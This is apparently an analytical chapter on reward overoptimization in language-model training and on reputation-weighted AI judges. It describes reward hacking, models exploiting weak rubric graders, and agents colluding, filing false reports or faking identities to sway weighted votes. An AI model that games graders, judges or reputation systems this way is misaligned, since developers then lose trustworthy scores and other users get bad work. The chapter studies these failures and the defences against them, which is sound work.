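Each component of a composite reward can stop tracking quality at a different level, so no single time to stop training suits them all. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of wording and diversity stood in for human ratings.

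When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both components together, and its highest point did not match the two separate proxy points. They attribute the shift to correlation between the components. The experiment shows that the proxy points depend on each other, but it covered only one pair of components, so it doesn't show how much a given correlation moves them.

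Their method replaces the fixed weights with weights that change during training, known as Lagrange multipliers. It keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each component to reach its proxy point. Each weight rises while its component is below that point and falls once the component is above it. In the most successful version, a weight can become negative, which penalises the model for overshooting.

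This version did better than PPO with fixed weights over five random seeds, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, as did using proxy points measured for each component separately. Another design, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each component, also performed worse. Moskovitz and colleagues think its conflicting goals made training unstable.

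Finding the targets took ten preliminary runs, though tuning the fixed weights for the comparison took just as many. A variant searches for the targets within one longer run, but it sometimes settled on a combination that was only locally best. All versions need some access to a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested only two components, while a rubric with thirty criteria would need thirty targets.

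### Rewards for form

A small 2026 experiment compared three rewards by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems, with a single random seed. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

| Reward | Answers with correct tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
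| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × tags | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The accuracy column counts an answer as correct only if its last number is right, whereas the accuracy reward accepted the right number anywhere in the text. With the tags-only reward, accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 after 20 steps. Once every attempt has correct tags, all advantages are zero and the reward does nothing to bring accuracy back up.

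In this experiment, the composite reward improved both qualities, and leaving a quality out did far more harm than giving it a modest weight. One seed and 50 test problems are too few to distinguish 0.335 from 0.325, but the drop to 0.025 is much too large to be sampling noise.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately built a composite reward that does not measure task performance. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward gave a weight of 1.0 to the number of citations, 0.7 to legal jargon and 0.3 to length, each measured in standard deviations from the original model's average. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because the share of responses with a readable "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 0.900 to 0.109.

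Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as a lawyerly policy that never commits, and call it the Saul Goodman effect after a television lawyer. However, many responses may have run out of room before they reached the answer, because the prompt required the answer to come last and generation stopped at 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

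They also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to such a reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally lawyerly text with or without an answer, so both kinds of text earn the same reward. The token limit then makes not answering the better choice, because the answer line takes up space that could hold rewarded text.

Length had the smallest weight but changed the most, from 107 to 193 words. Differences in effective weight may explain this. Length varies in practically every group, but before training, responses to the test questions contained only 0.056 citations on average. If the training questions were similar, at least 63% of groups of eight responses contained no citations, and in those groups citations had no effect on the advantages.

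One remedy is to add a term worth +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the other components, against about 1.0 for a typical response late in training. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that correctness needs a weight of more than about 2 for a short correct answer to match such a response. That figure assumes the model knows the answer. A model that is right 55.6% of the time, as this one was before training, gains only 0.11 on average by answering, so the weight would have to be about 19. A much smaller weight is enough for a long response with room for an answer line. Asking for the answer first and ending the length reward below the token limit would take almost no effort.

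Early stopping would have had to happen before step 45 of 476, because accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.007 at step 45, so a loose limit on it would not have helped.

A score meant to expose this kind of reward hacking has to measure something the reward doesn't. Sahoo and Shenk designed such a score, but they based it on citations, jargon and length, which the reward also measured. After training, it was close to its maximum for nearly every response, right or wrong.

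### Rubrics and outside judges

Many developers now grade open-ended answers with rubrics, which are composite scores made up of many criteria that a judging model marks as met or not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and checked the results with three frontier models from different families.

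This design separates two faults. One is that the training grader credits a criterion that the outside judges consider unmet. The other is that strong graders using the rubric prefer an answer that judges without the rubric rate as worse overall.

Training with weak graders produced large gains that the outside judges didn't confirm, and the policies exploited these graders more as training went on. The graders kept making the same mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, such as naming a drug's dose but not its risks. They also counted points that an answer only implied, and accepted text that was merely on a related topic. Stronger graders still made these mistakes, but far less often.

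Using a stronger grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. Graders given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model had improved on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but its answers had become less factually correct, concise and relevant. If a rubric lists only what an answer should contain, a false or irrelevant sentence doesn't lower the score, and adding more sentences may satisfy another criterion.

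The judges without a rubric aren't necessarily right. In medicine, a judge relying on a general impression could miss an omitted warning that a rubric would catch. Developers can use the disagreement to choose which answers an expert should read, but not to determine which model is better.

Outside judges are also expensive, since a panel of three needs three verdicts from large models for every answer it checks. They stay independent only while nobody optimises against them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a panel can share a preference, such as one for long answers, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose its common blind spots. A developer who saves a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one the panel scores highest is already optimising against the panel, through best-of-n selection.

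Rezaei and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the probabilities that the policy gives to its own text. The gap tracked the outside judges' ratings closely enough to show when a policy trained with a weak grader stopped improving. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

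### A hidden component

A grader's preference for certain words or phrases acts like an extra component that nobody wrote down. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments that added such a component on purpose. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". The reward was

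(1 − h) × visible + h × hidden

The visible part of the score measured how well the text followed the rules. The hidden part was 1 if the text contained the word "silver" and 0 otherwise, and the prompt never mentioned it. Prime Intellect kept the hidden part the same and changed how it calculated the visible part.

| Visible reward | Its course in training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
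|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text passes every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible reward was stuck. If all attempts in a group get the same visible score, the hidden component alone determines which of them training reinforces, however small h is. Prime Intellect concludes that moderately difficult tasks protect best against reward hacking. The table supports this, but it has only one figure for each setting, so a gap such as the one between 47 and 51 may be due to chance.

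Attempts to block the word backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, and the model adopted the word more readily. The company's explanation is that the rule made the visible reward harder to improve. If the visible reward is an average of ten checks, breaking one lowers the total reward by (1 − h)/10 while the word adds h, so "silver" still raises the total whenever h is above 1/11. If the text already has another word with a "v", adding "silver" doesn't lower the visible reward any further. An instruction not to write about metals also failed. Use of the word rose sharply at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise came at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

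Rewards also amplified behaviours that were rare before training. In stories about an ancient forest, the word "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of texts before training and in half of them after 18 steps of training with a reward for it. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps. A developer who reads 300 outputs before training has a 62% chance of missing a behaviour as rare as "Tuesday" was.

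### Exploiting a score without training

A system can exploit a score even if nobody changes the model's weights. Wahi compares training with two other ways of raising a score: choosing among samples and rewriting the prompt.

For the first, Wahi constructs a model with five possible outputs. The best one has a true value of 0.9, and the model produces it 16% of the time. Another has a true value of only 0.1 but gets the highest proxy score, and the model produces it once in 200 attempts. Best-of-n sampling then has these expected results:

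| Samples per question | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The system usually finds a good output with 8 samples, but with 1,000 it almost always finds the output that the scorer overrates. Testing the scorer on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably not have revealed that output. Limiting the number of samples helps, but choosing 8 as the limit requires knowing the true values, and the same limit would miss possible gains if the scorer were sound.

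Prompt optimisation repeatedly edits a model's instructions and keeps the edits that raise a score. In a production system that Wahi describes, one edit led the model to use a judge's preferred vocabulary when explaining the defects it had found. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

A developer can read and undo an edit to a prompt, unlike a change to the weights. But limiting the number of edits doesn't limit their effect, because a single line can change behaviour on every future input. In a second version of the five-output example, the scorer overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. Wahi represents prompting in this example as a restricted shift in the output probabilities, and even this reduces the true value from 0.31 to 0.04.

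### Training against many plausible rewards

Most of these remedies need a trusted measure of quality, whether to set targets for the components, to check a grader or to choose when to stop. In the worst-case training that Liu and colleagues propose for uncertain weights, the assumed correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy takes its place. They rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. They then prove that training improves the true reward by at least

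r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the trained policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. The method trains the policy to maximise this guaranteed improvement.

Suppose r is 0.8 and two policies both reach P = 1. If the first has χ² = 2, its true reward has improved by at least 0.2. If the second has χ² = 5, the lower bound is −0.4, so it may be worse than the starting policy even though its proxy reward is the same as the first policy's. The second policy has moved further from the behaviour for which the correlation holds.

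In five test environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that penalises distance from the starting policy. This is unsurprising, because the method optimises the worst case. Its average rewards were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence for the method.

The drawback is caution, as with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. A developer who assumes a low r gets a policy that stays close to the starting one and misses improvements that a good proxy would have brought. Assuming too high an r makes the guarantee false. If r is really 0.5, the first policy's bound is −0.37 instead of 0.2. The theorem also doesn't cover actions that the starting policy never takes, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad they could be. To estimate r, someone has to rate a sample of the starting policy's attempts by the true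 standard, so the method still needs some trusted measurement, though less than the others.

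## Weighting judges by reputation

Many scores depend on several judges, and the developer has to decide how much each judge counts. The judges can have equal votes, or each can have a reputation weight based on its past record.

Reputation can also be a component of an agent's own score. A marketplace for AI agents might rank them by 0.7 × the quality of recent work + 0.3 × reputation. The weights determine how much a better reputation can offset lower quality. Here, raising reputation from 0.5 to 0.95 makes up for a drop of about 0.19 in quality.

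An agent may be able to build such a reputation on minor jobs and then exploit it on a major one. In the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, an agent's reputation is (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures). Eighteen successes give 0.95, and one failure after that lowers it only to 0.90. The formula counts every job equally, so an agent could do eighteen one-dollar jobs honestly, cheat on a thousand-dollar job and still look reliable. Similarly, a judge can vote correctly on easy cases until it has a large weight, then vote dishonestly on the one case that matters to its owner.

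### What a good record is worth

The usual way to combine scores from judges with different reputations is the reputation-weighted mean:

S = Σ Rₖsₖ / Σ Rₖ

Here sₖ is judge k's score and Rₖ is its reputation. If judges with reputations of 6, 3 and 1 score an answer 8, 5 and 2, the weighted mean is 6.5, compared with 5 if all judges had equal weight.

Suppose five judges decide whether an answer is right. One judge is correct 90% of the time, the other four are correct 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. With equal votes, the majority is right 78.6% of the time. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved that, when errors are independent and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). That gives the most accurate judge a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The other four weights total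 1.62, so the most accurate judge always outvotes them and the panel is right 90% of the time.

With weights proportional to accuracy, 0.9 and 0.6 in this example, the expert would still need two other judges to agree with it, as with equal votes. A reputation score that estimates accuracy, such as the Beta formula's, is therefore not yet a good voting weight.

Weighting by record also assumes that the record predicts the next verdict. A judge's accuracy on school mathematics may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on medical advice. The judges' errors must also be independent, because four copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and should count for little more than one judge. Somebody must have checked the past verdicts against a reliable standard. Judges must not change their behaviour once they have influence. If the expert in the example deliberately starts voting wrongly,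 the weighted panel is always wrong, while a panel with equal votes is still right 47.5% of the time.

### Judges that are also contestants

Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, use the reputation-weighted mean to train pools of four to nine language models together. Two models answer the same instruction, and the other models in the pool score both answers from 1 to 10. The weighted means decide which answer wins, and the models then train on the results. The game in the title is between the models and a program that learns which instructions produce the most informative contests. The judges are also contestants, and each judge's weight comes from its record as a contestant, whereas Rezaei and colleagues used outside judges to check rubric training.

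After each contest, a model's reputation changes by

(K/20) × (own score − opponent's score) × tanh(σ) × max(|Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, 0.01)

- K limits the size of the changes. It starts at 10 and falls to 5 as the model takes part in more contests.
- σ is the standard deviation of the model's last 20 reputation changes, and tanh(σ) turns it into a number between 0 and 1.
- z is the gap between the two reputations, divided by the square root of the sum of the two models' σ².
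- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the last factor is near 1 for a large gap in reputation and 0.01 for no gap.

Suppose K is 10, both models have a σ of 1, and one beats the other by 8 points to 4. The winner's reputation rises by 0.015 if the two models had equal reputations before the match, and by 1.28 if its reputation was 2 points above or below the loser's.

This differs from the Elo system in chess, on which Hahn and colleagues base their rule. In Elo, a favourite gains little from an expected win, so ratings stop moving once they predict the results. Under their rule, an expected win counts as much as an upset, and a favourite can keep gaining from weaker opponents. Hahn and colleagues also match models with very different reputations early in training, when K is largest, so an early lead may grow quickly even if it came from luck. They report that reputations settled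 by the fourth or fifth of eight rounds, but reputations change less as K and σ fall, whether or not the ranking is right.

The effect of a reputation lead on the judging depends on the reputation models start with. If every model starts at 10, a 5-point lead gives a model 50% more weight as a judge, but if they all start at 1,000, the same lead gives it 0.5% more.

The method had the best average over twelve benchmarks in all three pools tested, 2.1% to 7.4% above Sparta Alignment, an earlier method. Sparta Alignment already weights its judges by reputation in the same way, so this improvement is not evidence that weighting judges helps. According to the abstract, weighted judging accounts for part of the improvement, but none of the paper's ablations compares weighted judges with equally weighted ones. They vary the choice of opponents, the size of the pool and the program that selects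 instructions.

A model that competes well may still judge poorly. For example, it may write excellent code but give high marks to any confidently worded answer. Hahn and colleagues also warn that someone who controls one model could inflate its reputation to sway the judging, and so corrupt the training data of every other model in the pool.

### Accumulated weight

Votes with large weights can defeat a correct majority. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question and a program combines their answers. In its example, seven honest agents correctly give the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9 as (3, −1), while three colluders answer (3, 1). If earlier tasks have left each colluder with a weight of 5 and each honest agent with a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins 15 to 14.

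MiniRep adjusts these weights on every task, before the vote:

current weight = past weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

The quality of an answer, between 0 and 1, depends on how far other models agree with it and on the assessment of a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. The risk rises with signs of manipulation, such as instructions to the other agents or false claims that everyone agrees. If the colluders' answer shows no such signs but its quality is 0.4 below the median, their weights shrink to 30% of their former size and they lose the weighted vote 4.5 to 14. If the system blocks an agent's answer, further penalties reduce that agent's weight almost to zero.

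A separate rule limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. Three such agents with equal weights count as 1.11 agents. If the three colluders share a model, this rule alone cuts their total from 15 to 5.5. Honest agents share models too. If the seven of them run on three models in groups of three, two and two, their total falls from 14 to 6.5, which still beats 5.5. But if the colluders use three different models, they keep their total of 15, and the honest agents lose by 15 to 6.5 instead of 15 to 14. The rule also requires the system to know which model each agent runs on.

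Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with simulated attacks in which three of the ten agents were malicious. They used 100 tasks from each of three collections. Each collection had 112 attacked runs, one for every combination of seven kinds of attack, four mixtures of models and four choices of which agents were malicious. The table shows average scores on competition mathematics and programming. EigenTrust is an older reputation system designed for file-sharing networks.

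| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| Beta reputation | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

Without an attack, equal votes did better than both older reputation systems. Under attack, equal votes lost 15.5 points on mathematics and 27.8 on programming, while Beta reputation lost 0.9 and 2.9. In these tests, reputation weights were more useful for limiting dishonest agents than for finding the best honest ones. This protection was unreliable, since EigenTrust did slightly worse than equal votes on mathematics under attack.

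On mathematics, MiniRep beat the best alternative by 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 with one, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking the current answers rather than from resisting attackers. The detection rates on mathematics also support this interpretation. The small model rated about 98% of the malicious answers as low quality, while the component that flags attackers caught only about 35%. Every reputation method received the small model's ratings after each task, but only MiniRep used them before the vote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete systems and didn't measure each part's contribution.

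Results elsewhere were mixed. MiniRep led by only 0.2 points on programming under attack, and Beta reputation was slightly ahead on mathematics when all the agents ran on weaker models. On the third collection, where the task is to identify the emotions in a short text, MiniRep scored best on finding the exact set of labels but not on a measure that gives partial credit.

In one of the attacks, the malicious agents built a reputation by answering honestly for 30 tasks, then attacked on the remaining 70. On programming tasks, with the strongest models as the attackers in a mixed pool, equal votes scored 45%, Beta reputation 75%, EigenTrust 78% and MiniRep 81%. TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, scored only 51%. The other older systems coped fairly well because they kept updating during the attack, and a wrong answer on every task soon ruined the attackers' records. These systems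 can't adjust in time to an agent that attacks only once, so only a check on the current answer can help in that case.

The test conditions favored the defenses. There were always three attackers. After a warm-up period, the older reputation systems excluded the three lowest-weighted agents from each vote, and MiniRep's detector flags at most three agents per task. In practice, nobody knows the number of attackers in advance. The agents also didn't debate before voting, and nobody tried to design answers that would fool the small model.

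### Mixing true and false reports

In some systems, agents report each other for breaking rules, and the system weights each report by the reporter's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three such systems: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents were "bad". Some of these had instructions to win by any means, while others ran on models that the researchers had trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code and bad medical advice.

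At first, any report removed its target from the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the bad agents filed false reports against competitors, even when their training had nothing to do with reporting. As a result, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the agents trained on harmful material mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives, since a marketer benefits from removing any competitor, while removing an agent that overfishes saves fish for the agent that reports it.

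Their remedy is to judge each agent by its whole history of reports. In a mechanism called RepVote, an agent's reputation is

(α + valid reports) / (α + β + valid reports + false reports)

where α and β set the starting value. With both at 1, a newcomer starts at 0.5. This is the Beta formula again, with reports in place of jobs, and an agent can launder its false reports by mixing them with true ones. An agent whose reports are half true and half false settles at 0.5, the same as a newcomer. It can spend its true reports on trivial violations and save the false ones for its strongest rivals, because the formula counts both kinds equally.

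Counting each false report three times makes laundering harder. The half-and-half reporter then settles at 0.25, and an agent has to file three true reports for every false one to stay at 0.5. The change also lowers the scores of honest agents that make mistakes. A reporter that is right 90% of the time falls from 0.9 to 0.75, but it now has three times the reputation of the half-and-half reporter instead of 1.8 times.

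Two weaknesses remain. The score never reaches zero, so if the system adds up reputations to decide a case, four reporters whose reports are half valid and half false, at 0.25 each, outweigh one honest reporter at 0.75. An agent with a long record of valid reports also loses reputation slowly. After 100 valid reports, it can file 33 false ones before its reputation falls to about 0.5, even when each false report counts three times. Ye and Steinhardt's penalties that grow with repeated misbehaviour address this second weakness. When removing the same share of bad agents, their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the rule that acted on every report, but no mechanism was best in every setting.

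### Manipulation in a working registry

While the attacks on MiniRep and RepVote were simulated, Xiong, Li and colleagues looked for manipulation in a public system already in use in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. Anyone can rate the agents, and no central operator decides who may take part. Between late January and mid-May 2026, it gained more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains.

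A rating in this registry can be any number, positive or negative, with a label that the rater makes up. One rating may record the percentage of time a service was online and another a number of stars, so their average means nothing. A single rating can also move the average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the mean to τ. For an agent with 20 ratings and a mean of 60, one rating of 690 raises the mean to 90.

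If the registry capped ratings at 100, the same change would take 60 ratings, but these would still cost little. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. At those prices per rating, 60 ratings would cost $3.30 on Ethereum and 16 cents on Base, the cheapest of the three.

A median resists a single extreme rating much better than a mean does, but it isn't safer against many fake ones. With 20 honest ratings near 60, an attacker needs only 21 fake ratings of 100 to make the median 100.

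The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party acts under many identities. Xiong and colleagues searched the records for groups of accounts that seemed to be coordinated this way.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
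| Rated agents whose displayed reputation these reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These figures come from real records, but the flags are inferences from patterns of behaviour. Some of the accounts may belong to a company that automatically rates its customers' agents, which would make the ratings useless as independent opinions but not necessarily fraudulent. Most of the registered agents weren't doing business, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working address. The study is strong evidence that people will produce ratings in bulk when they are nearly free, but weaker evidence of how much harm those ratings do.

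An owner can sell an agent's reputation because ratings are attached to the agent's identifier, which is a transferable token. The buyer then gets a good record without having earned it.

### Fake and fresh identities

Better formulas can't fully solve the problem of fake identities. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this in 2005 for a large class of reputation systems, those that use symmetric reputation functions. They represented participants as points in a network, with arrows showing how much each one trusts another. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the participants are. Examples include counting every vote equally and PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages.

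In Cheng and Friedman's proof, an attacker creates enough fake identities to copy the whole network, including the participant with the highest reputation. The copy of that participant has the same pattern of arrows around it, so a symmetric function must give both the same reputation. The attacker then owns an identity tied for first place, and no symmetric function that ranks some participants above others can prevent this.

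An asymmetric function avoids this by starting from a participant whom the user already trusts. It can measure how much trust flows from that participant through the network, treating each arrow as a pipe with limited capacity. Fake identities can pass trust among themselves, but they can't widen the pipes that lead to them from honest participants. For a panel of AI judges, the trusted starting point can be a set of questions with expert-checked answers. If weights depend only on how judges answer those questions, fake judges gain nothing by praising one another. A judge could still earn its weight honestly and misuse it later.

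An agent with a bad reputation can also start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick model this as a repeated game in which players meet strangers and can change their names for free. Players can still sustain a good deal of cooperation, but only by treating newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. The paper shows that no other arrangement does substantially better in their model, so honest newcomers are treated badly because other people can change their names.

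In RepVote, with α and β both at 1, a new agent starts at 0.5, so the half-and-half reporter at 0.25 could double its reputation by registering again. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't allow this, because a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. In an open system, the designer could set α to 1 and β to 9 so that newcomers start at 0.1, but an honest newcomer would then need eight valid reports to reach 0.5. Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for entry, and having a trusted intermediary issue each person only one pseudonym. A developer who picks all the judges for a panel already controls entry, so fake and fresh identities are mainly a problem for open registries and public voting.

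### Gathering evidence on low-rated agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn changes the Beta formula in two ways that address the failures above.

First, evidence loses half its weight every three days, so nobody can live off an old reputation. Second, Cairn reports a score that stays near 0.5 until there is enough evidence:

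score = c × mean + (1 − c) × 0.5, with c = n/(n + 3)

Here n is the amount of recent evidence, and the mean is the Beta estimate. If an unrated agent receives one rating of 0, its Beta estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but its score falls only to 0.458. Ten perfect ratings would instead raise its score to 0.82. If no more ratings arrive, that score drops to 0.72 after three days and 0.56 after nine. Bad reputations fade at the same speed, so an agent with ten ratings of 0 recovers from 0.18 to 0.44 in nine days without any new ratings.

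Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agents, averaging over 100 random seeds. On average, the scores of unreliable agents that rated others honestly came within 0.017 of the agents' true success rates. When agents worked well at first and then turned bad, Cairn caught them before the simulation ended 95% of the time. These agents then received few requests until their bad ratings faded, after which they received more requests and Cairn caught them again.

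Some agents rated every other agent 0. While these slanderers were a minority, Cairn wrongly condemned almost no honest agents, but as the slanderers approached half of the population, it condemned nearly all the honest agents. Cairn doesn't weight raters by their own records, so only the honest majority limited the slanderers' effect. On all three ERC-8004 blockchains, the share of reviewers flagged as Sybils was well above the level at which Cairn failed.

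Chard and colleagues also used simulations to compare ways of assigning requests to agents. They measured how well the system identified agents that always answered wrongly, using the F1 score, which is 1 when the system flags every such agent and no others. The F1 score was 1.00 with random assignment, 0.94 with assignment in proportion to reputation, and 0.07 with a filter that sent requests only to agents with a reputation score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence.

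The filter failed because an agent that receives no requests receives no ratings. The simulations used a slightly more cautious version of the formula, but a single bad rating still lowers a new agent's score to 0.47, just below the threshold. The system is then left with one rating, which counts for less over time, and no way to get more. The filter does keep users away from bad agents, but it also excludes an honest agent with one unlucky or malicious rating, which then has no chance to earn better ones. Some requests therefore have to go to low-rated agents, and some users will get bad answers. Assigning requests in proportion to reputation limits the number of bad answers but makes detection slightly worse.

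A system can test a low-rated judge without affecting the result by collecting its verdict and not counting it. MiniRep does this by rating every agent's answer on each task, including those from agents it has excluded from the vote. An agent's record of suspicious behaviour begins to fade after three good answers in a row. A developer with a panel of model judges can also give a low-rated judge some cases with known answers and restore its weight only if it gets them right.

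## What sets the highest reachable reward

Even a carefully weighted panel of judges rejects some correct work, so a policy that never makes a mistake can still score below 100%. The reward ceiling is the highest observed reward that a policy doing the intended task perfectly could get from a given grader. A developer who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether a policy that has stopped improving at 78% still has much to learn or is already close to perfect.

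For a pass-or-fail grader, the ceiling follows from the earlier formula for observed reward. Writing a for true accuracy, FNR for the false-negative rate and FPR for the false-positive rate,

observed reward = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

A perfect policy has a = 1, so its observed reward is 1 − FNR. False positives don't affect it, because a perfect policy never submits a wrong attempt. A policy that gets everything wrong has a = 0 and scores FPR. Collecting the terms in a gives

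observed reward = FPR + a(1 − FNR − FPR)

Observed reward therefore rises in a straight line from FPR to 1 − FNR as true accuracy rises from 0 to 1. The difference between these two values, 1 − FNR − FPR, is known as Youden's J. If a grader rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, and a ten-point rise in true accuracy raises observed reward by seven points. If J is 0, every policy gets the same score, and if J is negative, more accurate policies score lower.

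Solving for a recovers true accuracy from the score:

a = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to language models that grade other models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human graders, whose errors also limit the highest reachable score. If a person accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a perfect model scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

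### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 70 are sound, 20 reject every correct answer, and 10 accept anything, including an empty file. A null policy, which does nothing, passes only those last 10.

| Policy | 70 sound tasks | 20 that reject correct answers | 10 that accept anything | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Solves half the sound tasks | 35 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
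| Null | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The usable range of the 100-point scale runs from 10 to 80, so a model that scores 45 is halfway along it, since (45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.5. A gain of 7 points is a tenth of the usable range, though only 7% of the full scale.

The scaled figure measures accuracy on the sound tasks only, because the grader gives no information about the 30 faulty ones. The model's true accuracy over the whole benchmark is 35% if it solves none of the faulty tasks and 65% if it solves all of them. The scaled figure of 50% is correct for the whole benchmark only if the model is equally accurate on faulty and sound tasks. If the faulty tasks are also the hardest, 50% is too high.

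Developers usually have to estimate the error rates from a sample of attempts that someone has checked. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by 1.4 times if J is 0.7 and by 5 times if J is 0.2. Chen and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't use the error rates and instead measures the average gap between grader and checker. Suppose a person checks 100 of the model's attempts and finds 52 correct, while the grader passed 46 of them. The grader's score is 6 points too low on this sample, so the estimate for the whole benchmark rises from 45% to 51%. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. However, it corrects the score of one model and doesn't give the ceiling.

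### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose the 20 tasks reject correct answers because their reference answers are wrong. A model can then pass one of them only by giving the same wrong answer, so a score above 80 requires matching the benchmark's errors. A model that scores 88 has given at least 8 of these wrong answers, and more if it failed any sound task. It may have memorised the published answers, found the answer file, or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference.

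Training can also teach a policy these errors, because when a task's reference is wrong, only an attempt that matches the error can get a positive advantage.

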